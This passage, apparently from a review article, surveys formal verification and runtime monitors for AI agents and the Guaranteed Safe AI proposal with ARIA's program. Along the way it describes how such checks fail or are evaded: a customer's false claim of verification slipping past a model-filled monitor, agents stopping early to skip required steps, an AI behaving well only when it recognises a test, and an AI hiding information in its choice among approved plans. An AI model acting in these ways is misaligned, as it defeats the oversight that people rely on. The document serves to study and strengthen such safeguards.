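Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec was smaller when He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and allowed only three planning retries. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals, but AgentSpec still had about four violations per run.

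Soteria writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, which raised the cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from $0.32 without a guardrail to about $0.80. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and their cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43 with Soteria.

### Verifying a workflow in Lean

Soteria checks with the authentication tool whether the customer has proved their identity. In many workflows, such facts come only from a language model's output. For these workflows, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, state their assumptions about the model and prove the rest in Lean. Their method has three layers.

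The first layer checks the structure of the workflow, for example that the agent can reach every step and that no step reads a variable before another has written it.

In the second layer, each step gets preconditions and postconditions. Lean proves that the preconditions of every step follow from what earlier steps have established, under an assumption called LLMExec:

if a step's preconditions are true, the model can carry out the step so that its postconditions are true

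In a refund workflow, one step might have the postcondition "identity confirmed", which the payment step requires as a precondition. Lean can prove that the payment comes only after the confirmation, assuming that each step achieves its postcondition. If the model writes "confirmed" without checking anything, the proof is still valid but the assumption is false. The assumption can also fail when the model is able to do a step correctly, because it may still make a mistake in a particular run.

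The third layer examines finished runs to find the step where the assumption failed. Lean or a Python program tests the precise conditions, and a language model judges those stated only in natural language. In one run, this layer traced a failure to a step that had accepted a software fix as verified while tests were still failing.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the workflows and their conditions, and Lean checked whether the conditions were compatible. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,460 of the conditions by hand and found 36 wrong, most of them too permissive. Correcting them did not change which workflows passed.

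Wang and colleagues used five models to compare three workflows that had passed the second layer with three that had failed. On 50 hard programming problems, the models solved 58.3% with the passing workflows and 43.5% with the failing ones. On 100 questions about AI research papers, they answered 36.6% and 27.5% correctly. The check therefore seems to find real weaknesses, although each comparison involves only six workflows. One failing workflow, for instance, had a step that was supposed to verify a fix using earlier evidence but had no access to the earlier conversation.

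The models still failed more than 40% of the programming problems whose workflow had been verified. Lean had proved that the steps fit together, but not that following them would lead to the right answer.

Other tools check a workflow's graph without assumptions about the model. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, which extracts graphs from four common software frameworks and handles up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of 18 workflows it examined, 55% failed a policy about human approval. Such a check could show that every route to a payment includes an approval step, but not that the model gives the approver accurate information.

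### Checking single calls

A workflow or plan can't be verified until it exists, but many agents decide each action only after seeing the result of the last one. Monitors such as AgentSpec are designed for these agents. An AgentSpec rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, a rule can block a refund if the customer isn't authenticated. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, and each rule took milliseconds to evaluate.

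A monitor's own code can contain mistakes, particularly if a language model wrote it. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, therefore verify the code before using it:

1. A user describes a policy in ordinary language, and a language model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action. The model also writes constraints that the function must meet.
2. The model lists ambiguities in the request. The user resolves them or, if no user is available, the model picks the most plausible reading.
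3. The model writes tests and corrects the function until it passes them.
4. Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, tries to prove that the function meets the constraints. If the proof fails, the error message goes back to the model.
5. While the agent runs, a language model reads the agent's inputs and outputs and fills in the function's arguments. The function then decides.

For the refund agent, the function could return

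authenticated and (amount <= 100 or approved)

Nagini can prove that this function never allows a payment of 150 euros without approval. But in step 5, a model has to decide from the conversation whether "authenticated" is true. If a customer writes "I have already been verified" and the model accepts this as true, the function correctly applies the policy to a false fact and allows the refund. Nagini's proof doesn't cover the model's decision or the translation of the user's request into constraints. Miculicich and colleagues say that users need to check the constraints themselves.

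On a benchmark of four kinds of attack, 51.9% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. None succeeded with VeriGuard, and the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks, about as many as with no attack. A language model that judged each action against the policy also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added the parts of VeriGuard one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that the proofs made the agent safer, although they might matter in cases the tests didn't include.

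*MENTOR* (2026) also relies on a language model during the run to label the user's request and some tool outputs as formal events. It then checks the order of tool calls with temporal logic and their arguments with a solver. MENTOR treats "done" as a call and blocks it while the task is incomplete, so an agent can't avoid a required follow-up by stopping early.

For *LEANGUARD* (2026), a language model drafted the policies, and people reviewed and corrected them. The resulting 45 Lean rules covered 43 tools across three customer-service domains and stayed fixed throughout the experiment.

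Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, a probabilistic monitor that estimates from recorded runs how likely an agent is to move from one state to another, and intervenes when a violation becomes likely. It reduced household agents' unsafe behavior by 65.37%, while the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. In driving simulations, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, without false alarms. Its statistical guarantees concern the accuracy of the warnings and depend on future runs resembling the recorded ones.

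### How strong is the evidence?

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 and reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for agents. The review covers VeriGuard and AgentSpec but not Soteria or Lean4Agent. No approach they reviewed combined soundness, completeness, scalability, faithful specifications and good task performance. The verified systems handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task can involve hundreds.

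The review rates the evidence for nine main claims on a four-level scale from High to Very Low. None was rated High. The two rated Moderate are that no agent scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark and that language models usually write syntactically valid temporal logic. Neither is about whether verification or enforcement works. The other seven were rated Very Low, which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

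These ratings may even be generous, because they start from High, whereas the guidelines behind the scale start observational studies at Low. The review also missed ten earlier studies that three of the authors found and judged eligible when they repeated the search in September.

The claim that blocking unsafe actions keeps agents from finishing their tasks is among those rated Very Low. It rests on a single study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026). The study's verifier intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

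This result is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it appears. The same agents without a verifier had no higher rate of safe success in any setting, so blocking cannot explain the low rates. The agents used two small open-weight models that completed fewer than 30% of tasks even when unsafe successes counted, and Sah and colleagues note that much larger models may behave differently. The "verifier" was also a learned judge, since the same language model that ran the agent checked its actions. The study does show that agents with a verifier used at least twice as many tokens as those without one.

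In later tests with stronger models, blocking had mixed effects. In He and colleagues' experiments, AgentSpec raised GPT-5.4-mini's safe success rate on airline tasks from 34% to 50%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate on retail tasks from 46.5% to 37.7%. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple checks on tool calls could improve both safety and task success. Some of the blocked actions would have silently corrupted the database and made the task impossible.

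Results also depend on what happens after a call is blocked. Agent-C, a system in the review, has the model generate a permitted call in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses to forbidden actions on the same set of attacks. When VeriGuard only blocked the action, the agent completed 38.1% of its tasks. When VeriGuard only told the agent which policy it had violated and asked for a new plan, the agent completed 62.1%, but 11.9% of the attacks succeeded because the agent could still take the forbidden action. Halting the suspicious tool call and also asking for a new plan stopped every attack and gave the 63.3% completion rate.

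## The proposal that AI should prove advanced AI systems safe

Soteria can prove that an agent follows a refund policy because a few contracts describe every tool the agent uses. Some researchers want similar guarantees for far more capable AI systems that act on the physical world, and they expect AI to help write the models, specifications and proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general proposal. Clark Barrett, one of its 17 authors, also worked on the ACAS Xu proofs of 2017.

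They argue that testing can't give enough confidence in such systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. A more capable system might also recognize a test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to make their systems safer through better theory, as bridge engineers did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade.

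The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The proofs about spacecraft docking had the same three parts on a small scale.

Suppose an AI system decides how much water to release from a reservoir. The level is now 60 units, and each hour it changes by

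inflow − release

The world model allows any inflow from 2 to 5 units an hour. The specification requires the level to stay between 10 and 100. The AI proposes to release 3 units an hour for 10 hours. The level can then fall by at most 1 unit an hour and rise by at most 2, so from a starting level of 60 it ends between 50 and 80, and the verifier accepts the plan. It would reject the same release rate for 24 hours, because the level could reach 108.

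The proof is about the plan, so the AI that wrote the plan can be an enormous network that nobody understands. Dalrymple and colleagues accept both this arrangement, in which the verifier acts as a gatekeeper, and proofs about the AI itself.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had earlier made a more radical proposal. They wanted powerful hardware to run only proof-carrying code, and dangerous equipment to act only after checking a proof of safety. If a terrorist group tried to use AI to make and spread a virus, DNA synthesizers would not make the sequence and drones would not fly. They expected AI to discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof, so most software in such a world would not be neural networks.

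Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation the axioms allow can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there is a way to violate it, which a hostile AI may find. But the axioms may allow situations that never occur. For example, the 24-hour plan for the reservoir cannot be proved safe, yet it is harmless if an inflow of 5 units never lasts all day. The theorem also puts no limit on a proof's length, so a proof may exist but be too long for anyone to find or store.

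Both proposals depend on five premises:

- The world model covers what can really happen.
- People can specify harm precisely enough.
- AI can find the proofs.
- The proof checker is sound.
- The system in use is the one that the proof describes.

### Modeling the world

Andrew Dickson, a critic of both proposals, argues that any such proof will be about a simplified and uncertain approximation of the world. Engineers formally verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but their proof didn't cover the physics of the landing, or even the possibility of a defective transistor in the lander's computer. Dickson adds that predicting physical outcomes requires detailed measurements of the starting conditions, which are usually unavailable.

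Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, replies to Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model can be inexact as long as it is a sound overapproximation, which means it includes everything that could really happen, and perhaps more. The reservoir model doesn't predict the inflow, but it is sound if the inflow always stays between 2 and 5. Measurements can also be imprecise. If the operators know only that the level is between 50 and 70, it will end between 40 and 90, which is still acceptable.

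Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people similarly. The model would list a set of possible behaviors rather than predict what a person will do, and the verifier would have to prove the plan safe for all of them.

The drawback is that a wider model lets the verifier approve fewer plans. If the reservoir's inflow could be anything up to 20 units, the level could reach 230 in 10 hours, so the verifier would reject the plan. One commenter on Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations could be feasible and still tight enough to prove anything. Another asked how anyone could overapproximate human psychology. Ammann's post offers no model of human psychology. It recommends the method for fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and says it is a poor fit for chatbots.

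**Probabilities and short horizons.** Dickson also objects that proponents promise a failure rate of zero. That is a fair reading of Tegmark and Omohundro, but Agustín Martínez Suñé points out that the 2024 proposal asks only for a failure rate with a known limit. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan with a proof for n steps is safe with probability at least

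(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the chance of an inflow outside the assumed range is at most 0.1% in any hour. The 10-hour plan is then safe with probability at least 99%. For a year-long plan, the same calculation guarantees only 0.016%. The true probability may be much higher, since one unusual hour rarely causes a flood, but the proof wouldn't show that.

Ammann therefore suggests verifying short periods and keeping a simple backup controller ready. The reservoir's backup could release 6 units an hour, which always lowers the level if the inflow is at most 5. The verifier then only has to prove that, for the next couple of hours, the AI won't raise the level so high that the backup can't recover. A monitor would compare the real inflow with the model and switch to the backup if they differ. Monitoring makes sense because the guarantee is conditional on the model, though the commenter who criticized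 overapproximations thought a real guarantee would make it pointless. However, the backup's safety depends on the same limit of 5, so it would fail too in a flood with an inflow of 8 units.

**DNA synthesis.** The disagreement is sharpest over biology. Dickson argues that nobody can prove a DNA synthesizer safe, because predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann answers that a narrower check would be enough. A program could compare every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair would let the virus enter. If none would, the virus can't infect people. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, because the model is conservative.

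Even this check is beyond current science, as Ammann concedes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proposals of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and noted that scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. The narrower property also leaves out some dangers, such as a DNA sequence that encodes a toxin, which could be harmful without helping a virus enter a cell.

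Dalrymple and colleagues also reply more generally to the claim that the world is too complex. The most worrying AI systems, they argue, are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires a world predictable enough to plan in. If such systems can exist, they argue, adequate world models can too. But a dangerous system needs a model good enough for only one plan, while a model used to guarantee safety has to cover every plan the verifier might approve. The dangerous system's model could also be a set of network weights that no person can audit.

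They also argue that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least puts them in writing. That makes mistakes easier to find, but the assumptions can still be wrong.

### Specifying harm

The reservoir's specification limits only the water level, so a plan that released 45 units in a single hour could satisfy it and still flood a town downstream. The more thoroughly an AI searches for the most profitable plan, the more likely it is to find one like this. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A rough definition of harm may be adequate for judging ordinary behavior but fail when a capable system optimizes against it.

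They rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 3, people write limited properties by hand, such as a rule that two vehicles never collide. Level 4 uses logical formulas in which neural networks define some human concepts, which carries the risks described earlier for concepts learned from images. At level 7, the specification would cover everything people might want in every situation.

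A chatbot that must never give harmful advice would need something close to the top of the scale, because whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do with it. Requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful doesn't solve the problem, because nobody has a reliable way to determine what a network believes.

Ammann would list the states that the system must not enter in each application, rather than define harm in general. Engineers could do this for a reservoir or a power grid, perhaps with AI that looks for surprising plans the specification permits, such as the one that floods the town. The AI can point out the missing rule, but people have to decide how much flooding is acceptable. This approach makes the premise much more plausible, but only because it excludes open-ended uses, where harm is hardest to define.

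An AI could also do harm through its choice among acceptable plans. If 1,024 plans pass the verifier, the choice of one can carry 10 bits of hidden information, perhaps to another AI system. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that only one plan meets the specification. The AI could then either give that plan or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If this requirement is too strict, a looser rule could limit the number of acceptable plans.

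### Finding the proofs

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that no AI could yet verify code well enough for their plan. The best result they cited came from a Meta system that had proved 82.6% of the theorems in Metamath, a library of formal mathematics. They suspected that machine learning was about to change automated theorem proving as quickly as it had changed other fields.

They were right about this. By late 2026, AI agents had written the proofs about fuzz tests and Signal's encryption code, on a scale no human team had attempted. Finding the proof is no longer the main obstacle for software with a clear specification.

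These results support the other premises less. The proofs about software start from a formal model of a processor, which engineers designed to follow exact rules. No comparable model exists for a human body or a national economy. Proofs about physical systems also remain much more limited, as the 2026 competition for controllers showed.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but saw little evidence that it would help with models and specifications, which he considered harder. He argued that this help would come too late if it came only from superintelligent AI. Ammann expected AI to help experts with formal models much as it helps programmers, with people still auditing the results. Language models have since become good at writing specifications for short programs, but that isn't evidence that they can model a physical system soundly.

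Researchers also obtained the proofs differently from how the original plan proposed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested training an AI only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover, so that it would have little knowledge of the outside world and no way to affect it. The large proof projects of 2026 instead used general-purpose models such as Claude and Gemini. A sound checker still protects users from false proofs, but these projects lack the isolation that was meant to limit other risks.

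### How far network verifiers are from language models

Size becomes a serious problem if the proof has to be about the AI's own network. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues organized, the networks ranged from ACAS Xu, with about 13,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million. Kimi K2.5, the open-weight language model used in the CLEVER audit, has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16.

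The number of parameters understates the gap, because the competition's input regions are small. A verifier may be able to verify VGGNet16 because the property concerns slight changes to one photograph, which leave most neurons in the same state. A useful safety property for a language model would have to cover far more varied inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. The property would also need a formula that defines which answers are unacceptable.

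Faster verifiers alone won't close a gap of this size. A gatekeeper avoids it by checking outputs, and Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid it by replacing the network with ordinary code. Writing that code requires first finding out what the network has learned. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside trained networks, would become good enough to do this automatically. They also considered asking an AI to write down its own knowledge as code, but worried that only an AGI could do so, and that by then it might be too late.

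### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Interpretability can also shorten proofs about the network as it is. In the example network, noticing how n1 and n2 are related gave a one-line proof.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea on small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Transformers are the networks behind most language models, and these had one layer and one attention head, a component that sets how much weight each item in the input gets. They trained the networks from 151 random starting points to output the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy over all possible lists.

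The simplest proof runs the network on every possible list. For lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, that is 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy, but each number added to the list multiplies the work by 64.

A shorter proof uses how the network works. Its attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number with the most weight to the output. Three numbers are therefore often enough to show that the network gets a list right: the largest, the largest of the others, and the last in the list, which the head uses to compute its weights. If the proof assumes the worst about everything else, it has to check only about 64³ (262,144) combinations. Some lists that the network gets right fail the check under this assumption, so the proof gives a lower bound on accuracy instead of the exact figure.

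Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations of how it works gave tighter bounds. A proof can therefore test an explanation, because a wrong or incomplete explanation leads to a poor bound.

The main obstacle was noise in the weights, which follow the simple pattern only approximately. A proof has to assume that all the small deviations add up in the worst possible way. Ten independent errors of about 0.1 each would typically add up to around 0.3, but a worst-case proof has to allow for a total of 1. In a deep network, these allowances could grow from layer to layer until the bound is too loose to prove anything.

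Later work extended the method to other small networks. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Its explanation led to a proof that ran three times as fast as checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. Earlier explanations of such networks gave no useful bound on accuracy. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a layer of ReLU neurons, which the transformers in the first study didn't have.

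These proofs are about real trained networks, but a short program can perform the same tasks perfectly. The specification is obvious, and researchers could check every input. A language model has no obvious specification and too many possible inputs to check, and nobody has explained one completely enough for a proof of this kind.

### Trusting the checker

Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but never the proof checker. They note that a checker for Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python, which is short enough for people to read. The same argument supports using untrusted provers in general, and it is the best established of the five premises.

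The proposal still needs some care, because the program that checks a proof can have bugs, as two Lean kernels did in July 2026. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no AI can prove a false theorem, however intelligent, but a superintelligent system would presumably search harder for such bugs. The rule against AI-written checkers may also be stricter than necessary, since con-leche, a Lean kernel written by Claude, came with its own machine-checked proof.

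### Checking that the proof matches the machine

Dickson asks how the owner of a DNA synthesizer could know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Its circuits might contain a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Taking it apart to check would be expensive and could create new security risks. Users of an AI service over the internet have even less evidence, since they can't see which program is running.

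Ammann replies that cryptography can link a proof to a system. In one version, a secure chip signs a statement that identifies the software it has loaded, and users compare this with the software named in the proof. The signature is reliable only if the chip is genuine and nobody has tampered with it. Tegmark and Omohundro would add sensors that detect tampering and erase the chip's secret keys, but users would still have to trust the sensors and the factory. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

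The software can also change between verification and use. Companies often round a network's weights to make it cheaper to run, so a proof about the original may not apply. Tumlin and colleagues address this by verifying a network for a range of weights. They took a small network that reads handwritten digits and let the weights in one layer vary by as much as rounding to 8 bits could change them. Their tool proved that the label would stay correct for 69 of 100 test images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The tool doesn't yet model the rounded arithmetic that such a network would use.

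Matching proofs to systems is therefore an active research problem, as proponents acknowledge. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for the British government's research program on these ideas, lists it among the questions that need further work.

### ARIA's change of direction

That program belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has put £59 million into it. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 proposal, was the program's founding director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build an international consensus that powerful AI should be used only through a gatekeeper.

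The program has since changed in three steps. In November 2025, ARIA canceled the part that would have paid a team to develop specialized AI for writing models and proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. According to Ammann, the £18 million set aside for that work went to modeling and verification software that AI agents and people will be able to use together.

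ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, and made cybersecurity the main focus. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the plan relied on the assumption that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, which ARIA now considers false. A gatekeeper protects people only from systems that operate behind it, so it can't stop someone who runs an open model without one. First-round projects could continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

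The third step was a new plan in May 2026. By then, Ammann had become director and Dalrymple technical advisor. The plan is based on the view that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and it aims to make society more resilient instead. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a post from ARIA's side, describes the work as divided into eight-week sprints so that teams can adjust their goals as AI improves.

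The five premises are easiest to satisfy in cybersecurity, because the world to model is mostly software and hardware, and a rule such as "no one can log in without a valid password" is fairly easy to formalize. AI has also already produced large proofs in this field. In the 2010s, a US military research program tested verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attacks by security experts. AI could make such protection much cheaper. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this isn't a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. A verified operating system could make it harder for an AI to break into a computer, but it wouldn't stop the AI from deceiving its user.

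ARIA still funds some work closer to the original aim. Alessandro Abate, another co-author of the 2024 proposal, leads one such project at the University of Oxford, on formally certifying AI agents that act in the world. Energy, transport and medical devices remain possible later applications under the new plan, and ARIA may open another round of funding for applications in 2027, the program's last year.

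Ammann's plan still requires trustworthy AI, because people will depend on AI to help write models and specifications, where a proof checker can't catch mistakes. How much of that work they can delegate depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is. The plan leaves open whether frontier AI models will remain steerable enough through 2030.
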